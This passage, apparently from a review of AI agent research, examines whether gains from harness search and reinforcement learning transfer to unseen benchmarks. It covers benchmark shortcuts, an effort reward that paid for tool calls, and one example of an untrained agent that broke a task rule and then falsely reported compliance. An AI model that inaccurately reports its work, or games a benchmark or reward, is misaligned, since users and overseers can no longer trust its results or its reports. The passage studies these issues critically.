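HDA describes O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on general improvement, because the auditor can disable only the shortcuts that it finds and can separate from the rest of the code. Any remaining shortcuts stay in H_neutral and count toward G.

G can also include gains from luck. If the auditor finds no shortcuts, O is 0 and G is everything left after test-time scaling, including any gain from the winner's curse. This may help explain two results on SWE-bench Verified, where HDA assigned 100% of the gains for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to G, but both harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The gains were 8.3 and 12.5 points on a search set of 48 tasks, which is only four and six more tasks solved. Even a large G therefore needs to be checked with a transfer test.

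The bounds also assume that the auditor classifies each change correctly. If the auditor disables a useful change, O will be too high and G too low. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a shortcut, as another study of ALFWorld illustrates. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided a harness's instructions into four parts and let a search rewrite one part at a time. Only rewriting the rules for checking and correcting actions made a significant difference, raising success on 134 held-out games from 64.2% to 76.1%.

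One of these rules told the agent not to repeat an action after the simulator replied "Nothing happens". Nguyen and colleagues consider such rules a form of self-correction. HDA audits a SkillOpt harness that contains almost the same instruction, and it treats ALFWorld's simulator rules as overfitting. Both views are reasonable, because not repeating a useless action is good advice almost anywhere, but a rule tied to one simulator's exact message may do nothing in another. To find out whether the gain depends on the exact wording, a tester could reword the message and measure the gain again.

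HDA limits O to between 0% and 100% of the gain, then limits T to what is left and assigns the rest to G. A negative remainder therefore appears as 0%, as it does for the CREATE harness that scored below its compute-matched baseline. In such cases, the raw scores are more informative. The compute match can also be approximate. AHE's harness for CREATE averaged 2.46 calls per question, but the researchers compared it with a baseline that made three, so the 75% they attribute to scaling may be slightly too high.

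### Matched budgets on Terminal-Bench

HDA matches the computation that the finished harness uses on each task. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also counted the attempts made during the search. They asked whether an agent would do better if it used those attempts to solve the tasks directly.

The study compared four methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Each method had five attempts per task and started from the same simple harness, which had a single command-line tool. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and chooses one. In sequential refinement, each attempt builds on the last. Harness evolution, based on AHE, uses the attempts to improve one harness for all the tasks. Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

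The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first column, the agents had to judge their own work. In the other two, they could use the benchmark's test programs to get feedback and to choose an answer. Pass@5 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | No tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
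| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. With them, it gained 2.1 points, while parallel sampling gained 14.4. These gains aren't directly comparable because parallel sampling used the tests to pick a successful attempt. Its pass@1 is therefore the best of five attempts, while harness evolution's is a single attempt with the finished harness. The pass@5 scores are more comparable, and they differ by only 3 points. Parallel sampling also has to run five attempts on every new task and needs a way to identify the right answer.

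The results show that harness evolution was a poor way to solve these particular tasks, but they are weaker evidence about whether it produced a better harness to keep. To test that, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average held-out score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget to ten rounds did not help Claude Opus 4.6, whose score went from 63.3% to 63.0%.

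Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting to the search tasks, but their results fit at least as well with the explanation that the search found little that helped on any task. Even when the search could use all 89 tasks and their tests, the resulting harness gained only 2.1 points on those same tasks, so there was little gain to lose. In the logs, the proposer's edits were sensible, but many of them recorded facts that a competent agent could have worked out during an attempt, and the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

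The test also could not have detected a small improvement. With 34 tasks and two runs per model, one extra success raises a model's score by about 1.5 points. The original harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% on the full benchmark in one set of runs and 56.9% in another, with nothing changed.

Wang and colleagues' experiment also differed from Lin and colleagues'. They turned off a component that gathers ideas from existing coding agents, because it could import solutions already tuned to the benchmark, and they ran five rounds instead of ten in the main comparison. Their result is good evidence that gains from harness search can be much smaller under stricter conditions, but it does not show how much of the original 7.3 points was real.

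### Gains on long games

The same study found clearer benefits in long games. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a better harness can add little on Terminal-Bench, since a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks current models can solve. New tools and notes might help more in unfamiliar games, which also give frequent feedback. For the games, they compared sequential refinement, which kept the harness fixed, with harness scaling, which let the agent revise it during each game.

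| Games | Model | Fixed harness | Harness revised during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 38.2 |
| EdgeBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| EdgeBench | GPT-5.4 | 45.9 | 49.8 |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual puzzles whose rules and goal the agent must discover. An agent's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols. When it could revise only its written notes, it finished one of the six levels and was still on the second after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote programs to read the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

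The large gains on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect extra computation. Each agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game, but thinking and running its own tools did not count toward that limit. With the full set of options, Claude Opus 4.8 ran its self-written tools about 132 times per game. Some of these tools searched through possible moves, which replaced counted actions with uncounted computation. That is a sensible way to play, but it means the two conditions had the same action limit without necessarily using the same amount of computation.

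EdgeBench is a stricter comparison because both methods had 12 hours, including the time spent revising the harness. Its agents write programs that play games such as NetHack. The gains were smaller, and revising the harness gave the higher score in seven of the ten combinations of game and model.

In both sets of games, the agent deliberately fitted its harness to one game. A program that reads the symbols in one puzzle may be useless in the next, so it would be a shortcut in a harness that was supposed to be general. But the agent wrote the program during the game from what it had observed, and the ability to write such programs could be useful in many games. To test whether that ability transfers, a tester should freeze the procedure for revising the harness and try it on new games, starting from the original harness each time.

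## Transfer results for agents whose model was trained

Nobody can inspect a model's weights for shortcuts the way they can inspect a harness, so the best evidence of what training taught is how the agent performs in environments it did not train in. In the OpenAgent experiments, Lv, Wu and colleagues found that models trained with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning did worse when their familiar tools changed. Studies that moved agents to a different environment had mixed results. Two trained small models in games, household simulators and a simulated shop, and found little average benefit or a loss in other environments. Others trained models on office work or similar tool-use tasks and found gains on most of the external benchmarks they tried.

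### Five environments, one at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used five environments: the simulated shop WebShop, the household simulator ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid and handling objects). The available actions differ between environments. For example, a WebShop agent can only search and click, while an ALFWorld agent can open, heat, clean and slice things.

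The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. The agent attempts each task eight times, and each attempt gets an advantage of

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight attempts. Training makes the behavior in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the task teaches the model nothing.

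Xi and colleagues trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with the 3B model first and the 7B model second. The native gains are on the diagonal.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 15.3 / 28.6 | 23.7 / 31.2 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.2 / 26.6 | 61.8 / 67.0 | – |
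| WebShop | +72.6 / +57.9 | +2.2 / +2.1 | +4.0 / +7.1 | +9.9 / −2.4 | +9.1 / +12.2 | +6.3 / +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +7.7 / +18.5 | +18.1 / +14.9 | +8.3 / +1.6 | −1.1 / −9.8 | +3.9 / +13.3 | +4.7 / +5.9 |
| TextCraft | −0.8 / +9.7 | −1.5 / +1.0 | +59.4 / +47.3 | −2.2 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +11.0 | −0.7 / +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +6.6 / +5.7 | −0.2 / −1.6 | +10.4 / +2.5 | +78.6 / +65.4 | +2.9 / +5.9 | +4.9 / +3.1 |
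| BabyAI | +13.1 / −18.3 | −1.0 / −1.8 | +2.3 / +5.6 | −8.7 / +1.6 | +24.7 / +21.8 | +1.4 / −3.2 |

Training the 3B model on ALFWorld raised its score there by 78.6 points and its scores in the other environments by an average of 4.9. Averaged across all five training environments, the 3B model gained 50.7 points in the environment it was trained on and 3.3 in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.07. The 7B model gained 41.5 and 3.4 points, a ratio of about 0.08. Scores in the other environments rose in 28 of 40 cases.

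An in-distribution test would have made the results look much better. After the 7B model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its success rate on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

Some of the transfer can be explained by better searching. SearchQA training raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In Xi and colleagues' example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details. Training on other tasks did not always improve searching. An agent trained on ALFWorld kept repeating nearly identical searches on SearchQA until it failed.

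The worst result came from BabyAI training, which cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without one. The same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, which this explanation does not predict, though it may still be right. Retraining the 7B model without the list would test it. Each result appears to come from a single training run, so some of the unexpected results may be due to chance.

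The gains also depended heavily on the test environment. Every agent trained in another environment improved on TextCraft and BabyAI, but the average change on SearchQA and ALFWorld was slightly negative for both models. Xi and colleagues note that SearchQA and ALFWorld check actions strictly and give little feedback. But they classify TextCraft as equally strict, with equally sparse rewards, so these properties can't fully explain the difference.

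### Training in several environments

In the same study, Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 possible ordered pairs. The second round of training lowered the agent's score in the first environment by an average of only 2.0 points, so the agent forgot little. In the second environment, the agent beat the score from training there alone in 5 of 20 cases and averaged 2.3 points below it, although Xi and colleagues say that sequential training generally matches or beats training in the second environment alone.

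The scores in the three environments that neither round used are more relevant to transfer. Averaged over all 20 orders, the agent gained 3.8 points there, only slightly more than the 3.4 it gained after training in one environment. Particular pairs did much better or worse. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0%, higher than after training in either one alone. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered the BabyAI score from 67.0% to 49.7%, even though each of them alone had raised it.

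The order of training also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6%, while the reverse order gave 25.0%. Xi and colleagues suggest that it helps to start with the environment that gives more feedback.

Finally, they trained the model in all five environments, either in sequence or on a random mixture of tasks, and the two approaches led to similar scores. This helps anyone who wants one model to handle all five, but it doesn't show how the agent would do in an unfamiliar environment, because none was left to test.

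### When training lowers scores elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses rather than small gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in one of four environments and tested it in the others, running each experiment three times. The environments were WebShop; ALFWorld; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck; and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

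The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting agents. They gave the first a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They gave the second a supervised warm-up on expert solutions from SciWorld and on the first agent's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the second agent's results.

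| Trained in | Native gain | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before training | – | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | – |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – | −2.2 |

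All 12 of this agent's scores outside the training environment fell. But the agent already knew three of the four environments from its warm-up, so much of the table measures how well it kept earlier skills, not whether new skills carry over to an unfamiliar environment. Sokoban is the only environment that neither starting agent had seen during warm-up. The first agent's Sokoban score rose slightly, from 12.5% to 14.0% after training in ALFWorld and to 12.8% after training in WebShop. The second agent's score fell in both cases.

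Liu and colleagues proposed two properties to explain why some training environments did less damage than others. State information richness is how much information the agent has to process at each step, which they measured by the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is how hard it is to make a long plan that reaches the goal, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50.

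| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks elsewhere (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Training in the two environments that do well on both measures hurt performance elsewhere the least. Realism did not seem to help, since training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved performance in SciWorld better than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did.

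This is weak evidence, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because almost any two properties can be made to fit four environments. The measures are also crude. Failures count as 50 steps, so the step count mostly reflects how often the starting agent fails, and it ranks the environments in exactly the reverse order of their starting scores. Sokoban's published example state contains a long block of fixed rules, so its character count may overstate how much the agent has to process at each step.

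### Distractors, warm-up and thinking

Information richness is easy to change, so Liu and colleagues tested it experimentally. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, without changing the task, the actions or the reward. For example, an ALFWorld agent might read about a cracked mug, and a WebShop agent saw extra advertisements.

The distractors raised 11 of 15 scores outside the training environment, lowered three and left one unchanged. After WebShop training, for example, the second agent scored 25.8% on ALFWorld with distractors and 17.0% without. Gains in the training environment changed little. Adding distractors is an easy way to limit the harm training does to scores elsewhere, but only the 25.8% score was higher than before training. It's also unclear whether the improvement came from the amount of information. The added text varied at random,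 which may have helped by making it harder for the agent to memorize the exact wording of its states. Adding the same text every time would separate the two explanations.

The warm-up protected scores in the environments it covered. Training in Sokoban cut the first agent's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the second agent's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The warm-up data for ALFWorld and WebShop included the agent's failures as well as its successes, so seeing how an environment responds may be enough to make the skill last. In Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, the second agent lost more than the first. WebShop training cut its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% but barely changed the first agent's. Sokoban is the only environment the warm-up didn't cover, so the finding about uncovered environments needs more support.

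Liu and colleagues also compared agents that reasoned in writing before each action with agents that gave only the action. Reasoning made no consistent difference to native scores but usually raised scores in other environments, with exceptions mostly on Sokoban. After ALFWorld training, the second agent scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent that has to explain its actions is less likely to learn shallow rules.

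However, the agents trained without thinking were also tested without it, and Liu and colleagues give no starting score for an agent that does not think. Some of the difference may therefore come from thinking during the test rather than from what the agents learned in training.

### Office tasks and five external benchmarks

The most extensive positive result comes from Surge AI, a company that builds training environments for agents. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, about 10 billion of them active at a time. The 363 training tasks covered 27 kinds of professional work, such as editing spreadsheets, scheduling and web research, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls.

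The model first learned to reproduce 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another open model, Kimi K2.6, on the same tasks. It then went through one pass of reinforcement learning with GSPO, which is related to GRPO and also compares attempts within a group. The table gives pass@1 before training and after both stages.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native holdout (40 tasks) | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 | – |
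| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 | 0.55 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 | 0.33 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 | 0.30 |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 | 0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 | 0.16 |

The average gain on external benchmarks was 5.4 points. The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most impressive, because repairing software is very different from office work and the 5.8-point gain is about 42 more solved tasks out of 731. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks.

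### How the trained agent behaved

Mehta and colleagues also compared the agent's behavior before and after training. They had Claude Opus 4.8 find where failed attempts went wrong, then checked its reports against the logs. They found four differences in both office tasks and code.

The trained agent chose more sensible immediate goals. In a Toolathlon task about a website, the untrained agent calculated conversion rates by dividing clicks by store views, got rates above 100% and carried on, while the trained agent divided store views by clicks. The trained agent also made better use of what it found. When a workbook's formulas came back as text, the untrained agent treated the values as missing, while the trained agent reopened the file to read the calculated results.

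The other two differences were in following the task's rules and checking work against the source data. In one holdout task, every course in a student's schedule had to be second-year level. The untrained agent noted this rule, broke it while fixing a different problem, and then reported that the schedule complied. The trained agent followed the rule. In another holdout task, the untrained agent built a library catalog after reading only part of a spreadsheet and checked the catalog only against itself. The trained agent first compared two views of the source data to make sure it had everything.

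These examples can't show how common the differences are. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) explain in a companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, that they drew the cases from 103 tasks that the untrained agent failed and the trained agent passed. Any improvement in behavior will look consistent in a sample chosen that way. The sample includes 12 newly solved holdout tasks, but the published score of 27.5% on 40 tasks means only 11 passes, so at least some of the cases must come from runs not counted in the published scores.

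Counts over all 731 pairs of SWE-Bench Pro attempts are better evidence:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only commands per attempt | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Share of retrieved text already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines added by the final patch | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Files changed that the reference solution also changed | 2.69 | 3.08 |
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
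| Attempts with an edit after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

After training, the agent repeated itself less, wrote much smaller patches and tested its work about twice as often. These are reasonable habits for any programmer, and a shortcut tied to one office tool seems unlikely to produce them. However, the changes do not prove that these habits caused the gain. The share of attempts with a formal test rose by 36 percentage points, but the share of solved tasks rose by only 6, so many of the extra tests did not lead to a correct solution.

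Ritchie and colleagues' paper is a further analysis of the same experiment, not a replication. It has a different title and lead author, but the model, training tasks and scores are the same.

### Weak points in the Surge AI result

Mehta and colleagues disclose most of the study's weaknesses. The largest external gain was on Toolathlon, which shares some tools with the training environment. Excluding Toolathlon, the average external gain is 4.4 points. The τ²-Bench figures come from an earlier round of evaluation than the rest. Surge AI did only one full training run, so it is unknown how much the gains would vary if the training were repeated.

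A more interesting problem is that the reward paid for effort. The untrained model rarely completed a task. In a trial with four attempts per task, it fully solved only 16.8% of them, and a reward for complete success would have taught it nothing on the rest. The researchers therefore gave partial credit, r_g, for the share of the grader's criteria that an attempt met. If that share was below one half, the reward was the larger of r_g and

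e = 0.05 × min(number of tool calls, 6) + 0.05 × (ended normally) + 0.05 × (used several different tools)

where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. An attempt that met none of the criteria could thus earn 0.40 by making six calls with a variety of tools and finishing properly.

The effort reward may have taught the agent to keep trying and submit something, which would raise its score on any benchmark where it used to give up. In an earlier set of Toolathlon results, the largest gain was in office tasks, from zero to 16.5%. Gains in finance (25.0% to 35.1%) and shopping (50.0% to 61.5%) are harder to explain this way, since the agent was already completing many of those tasks. Persistence is useful to users too, but it is a simpler skill than better planning. Training without the effort reward would show how much of the gain comes from it, but Mehta and colleagues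 did not do this. Ritchie and colleagues do not mention the effort reward when they describe the training, so someone who read only their paper could easily miss the issue.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two stages of training, so some of the transfer may have come from imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from practice on the tasks. A second and third pass over the same 363 tasks made the agent worse, which suggests overfitting.

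### Other positive results

In Surge AI's CoreCraft study, Mehta and colleagues used a different model and a much narrower environment, limited to customer support. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks. The model's score on 150 held-out tasks rose 11.4 points, from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench, 6.8 on Toolathlon, and 4.5 and 2.0 on two BFCL tests of single-turn function calls.

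The Toolathlon gain is fairly solid. It is an average over three evaluation runs, and the share of tasks the agent solved in all three rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. The transfer ratio is about 0.6, although most Toolathlon tasks are unrelated to customer support. Mehta and colleagues credit the realism and variety of their tasks and the quality of the expert-written grading criteria. This is a guess, because they did not train on a less realistic version for comparison, and Liu and colleagues' Sokoban results are some evidence against realism as the explanation.

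Evidence from outside Surge AI supports the same conclusion. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes a stage of reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic MCP environments. That stage added 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 points on τ²-Bench's retail tasks. The baseline was the same model just before that stage, so earlier training does not inflate these gains.

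Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, trained Qwen3-8B on travel-booking tasks using stored responses from Booking.com. The model's score rose from 34.4% to 36.4% on their native benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, which tests chains of dependent calls to the same kind of service. It rose more, from 10.5% to 16.1%, on the agentic part of BFCL-V4, which uses web-search and memory tools.

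That is a transfer ratio of 2.8, but the native gain is too small and uncertain for the ratio to mean much. ComplexFuncBench scores are reported for 18 versions of Qwen3-8B trained on synthetic tasks, and only this one beat the untrained model. Its 2-point gain may be due to chance, because it was chosen as the highest of 18 scores. The BFCL gain is more trustworthy because BFCL played no part in the choice. That gain did not extend to BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where the score fell from 41.6% to 40.2%, and the overall BFCL score rose by only 1.8 points.

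### Why the results differ

The results differ less in points than in ratios. Xi and colleagues' agents gained an average of 3.4 points elsewhere, and Surge AI's office-trained agent gained 5.4. Their ratios were under 0.1 and about 0.3, mainly because the native gains in the simple environments were so large. It is still unclear why some training reliably helped elsewhere while other training often did harm.

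Breadth of training is the explanation with the most direct support. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports that going from 100 to 422 training environments raised the score on BFCL v3 from 35.0% to 37.5% and on τ²-Bench from 27.3% to 32.4%. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments and finds that more environments help models of three sizes, though the last ten add less. More environments usually also means more tasks, so neither comparison isolates the effect of variety. But variety seems to matter more than volume, since Cheng and colleagues found that up to six times as many examples of the same workflows brought no consistent benefit on their native benchmark. *DIVE* (2026) suggests that the important factor is the range of tools and of ways to combine them. It finds that this range kept growing during reinforcement learning as the reward rose, which fits the idea but does not test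 it.

The number of training environments can't fully explain how well training transfers. Training on CoreCraft, which has one company and 23 tools, transferred well. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, adding a second environment gained only 0.4 points on average. Variety within one environment may substitute for training on several, but none of these studies compares the two.

Model size may explain the difference, because the Surge AI models are 15 or more times as large as those in the two less favorable studies. Among small models, size has no simple effect. Xi and colleagues' 3B and 7B models had almost the same average gain outside their training environments, but TextCraft training helped the 7B model more and BabyAI training hurt it more. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, and all three improved on new combinations of familiar environments. On tasks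 longer than those in training, the two larger models kept improving through the later training stages while the smallest got worse, so very small models may have a particular problem with long tasks. Nobody has trained a small model on Surge AI's tasks or a large one only in ALFWorld, so it is untested whether size explains the difference in results between models with 8 billion and 122 billion weights.

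Another untested explanation is that the tool protocols are similar. Surge AI's training environments and Toolathlon all use MCP, whereas each of the simpler environments has its own format for actions, so an agent might have gained partly by getting used to the protocol. Two findings suggest that gains don't depend on a shared protocol. Cheng and colleagues' model gained 5.6 points on BFCL's agentic tasks when it used its built-in format for tool calls, and 5.3 when it received the tools as ordinary prompt text. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learned to predict what a terminal would return, and its predictions for MCP tools improved by 5.0 points despite the different syntax, though this doesn't show that it would use those tools better. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one through MCP and one through another interface, and compare their gains on an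 MCP benchmark.

Room for improvement explains little of the difference in transfer between benchmarks. Xi and colleagues' 7B model started at 26.6% on ALFWorld and lost an average of 1.4 points after training in other environments. On BabyAI, where it started at 67.0% and had much less room to improve, it gained an average of 10.6 points. The idea is more plausible for agents that often stop early, because they have an easy way to improve on almost any benchmark. This explanation relies on the effort reward and is also untested.

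The starting agent and the length of training may matter as much as any of these. Liu and colleagues' agents had already practiced in most of the test environments, so they had more to forget than a model that had not. Extending their SciWorld training from 150 to 240 steps raised the gain on SciWorld from 20.2 to 41.8 points, but it also raised the average loss in other environments from 2.2 to 4.0. Surge AI evaluated its office-trained agent after a single pass of reinforcement learning. It also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, partly because earlier research had found it causes less forgetting.

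## Transfer results for agents whose harness was tuned

Gains from tuning a harness may not carry over to other tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* traced about half of the gains from harness search to shortcuts, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. Researchers usually test transfer by freezing the tuned harness and running it with the same model on another benchmark.

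Most published tests of this kind change the tools very little. In a coding benchmark, the environment supplies files and a command line, and the harness supplies the functions for reading and editing files and running commands. An agent whose harness was tuned on one coding benchmark therefore uses the same functions on the next. The test measures transfer to unfamiliar tools only if the external benchmark makes the agent use functions, or a way of calling them, that were not part of the tuning. In four of the five main studies, the researchers were also testing a method of their own.

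### Medical skill libraries and a change of interface

The clearest test of a new interface comes from Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, a method for building skill libraries. A skill here is a short written instruction that the harness adds to the prompt. It says when the instruction applies and what to do, and it gives an example. After each batch of tasks, a language model reads the failed attempts and proposes edits to the library. GRASP then tries each edited library on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It accepts an edit only if

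(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀

where F is the number of previously failed tasks that the agent now passes and R is the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. The edited library is c, and the subscript 0 marks the current one. An edit therefore has to fix more than it breaks, and it can't cause more failures among the previously passed tasks than the current library does.

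Moll and colleagues used three benchmarks in which agents work with patient records stored in FHIR, a standard format for health data. In MedAgentBench, the agent looks up records and places orders. MedAgentBench-v2 adds multi-step decisions but keeps the same tool-calling convention. In FHIR-AgentBench, the agent calls tools through Python and answers questions about records in free text. As a control, the researchers built a library on DBBench, a set of general database tasks. All experiments used gpt-oss-120b. The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks.

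| Library built on | MedAgentBench | MedAgentBench-v2 | FHIR-AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 40.6% | 61.1% | 51.5% |
| MedAgentBench | 88.8% | 78.1% | 47.2% |
| MedAgentBench-v2 | 51.6% | 76.9% | 45.7% |
| FHIR-AgentBench | 45.3% | 67.2% | 58.2% |
| DBBench (non-medical) | 38.5% | 57.8% | 48.3% |

The MedAgentBench library raised the v2 score by 17.0 points, a transfer ratio of 0.35, and did slightly better there than v2's own library. The v2 library raised the MedAgentBench score by 11.0 points, a ratio of 0.70. The DBBench library lowered every medical score by two or three points, so the gains didn't come from having just any library.

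On FHIR-AgentBench, however, the agent did worse with either MedAgentBench library than with no library, even though the subject was still medical records. Moll and colleagues explain that skills written for one calling convention led the agent to make malformed calls under the other. They conclude that the libraries hold procedures for one environment and its interface rather than general skill with medical records.

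This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the whole table. The FHIR-AgentBench library still raised MedAgentBench scores by 4.7 and 6.1 points, although the interfaces differ just as much in that direction. Perhaps its skills contain less about call format. Chance may also play a part. Across repeated runs of the whole procedure, the MedAgentBench library's score on FHIR-AgentBench had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, which is more than the 4.3-point drop, and the irrelevant DBBench library did almost as much harm. The evidence that the gains disappeared with the new interface is therefore stronger than the evidence that the libraries did active damage. Rewriting only the call-format instructions and rerunning the library would show how much of the loss those instructions cause.

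### Moving to another model is a different test

Moll and colleagues also moved libraries between models while keeping the benchmark the same. The library that gpt-oss-120b had written for MedAgentBench raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score from 54.2% to 79.7% and GPT-5.4's from 45.1% to 72.4%. The same kind of library lowered gpt-oss-120b's own score on FHIR-AgentBench, so a harness can evidently transfer well to other models but badly to other tools.

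This makes sense, because a fact about a benchmark's interface is equally useful to different models. For instance, STeP's rule for finding profile pages could help almost any model on WebArena. Success with a second model is evidence that the tuning did not just exploit the first model's quirks, but it is not evidence against overfitting to the benchmark. A benchmark-specific shortcut may well transfer across models better than a real improvement does.

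Scores also depend on which model writes the library. On MedAgentBench task types left out of training, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% with its own library and 77.8% with one written by GPT-5.4. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score from 41.7% to 71.1%. Moll and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can state facts about the environment that a weaker one can follow but would not have worked out. On the familiar task types, however, gpt-oss-120b scored 12.8 points lower with the GPT-5.4 library than with its own.

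Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar test in *MemoHarness*. They tuned a harness on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.3-Codex and then ran it with six other models. All six improved, by 3.8 points (GPT-4.1) to 23.3 points (GLM-5). The average gain was 10.0 points, slightly more than GPT-5.3-Codex's own gain of 8.4. (The paper's average of 9.8 seems to include GPT-5.3-Codex.) This looks better than the partial transfer between models that Ursekar and colleagues found with HarnessOpt-Bench, but every score comes from the same 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with the same terminal. A separate experiment in the same paper tests the harness elsewhere.

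### MemoHarness on six other benchmarks

MemoHarness divides a harness into six parts that a search can edit: how it builds the prompt, uses tools, sets the model's generation options, orders the model calls, manages memory and processes the output. During the search, the program diagnoses each attempt and stores the diagnosis in an "experience bank", along with general patterns it finds. For each new task, the harness looks up relevant experience and adjusts itself without any feedback. Huang and colleagues therefore transferred the harness to other benchmarks together with a record of the tasks it was tuned on.

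The researchers tuned three harnesses, one on Terminal-Bench, one on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and one on FinanceAgent (analysis of financial documents with tools). They then ran all three with GPT-5.3-Codex on six other benchmarks, using the Codex harness as the baseline. The table gives the gains in percentage points on the four benchmarks where any score changed.

| Harness tuned on | Native gain | MMMLU (general knowledge) | StrongReject (refusing harmful requests) | LawBench (legal reasoning) | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) |
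|---|---|---|---|---|---|
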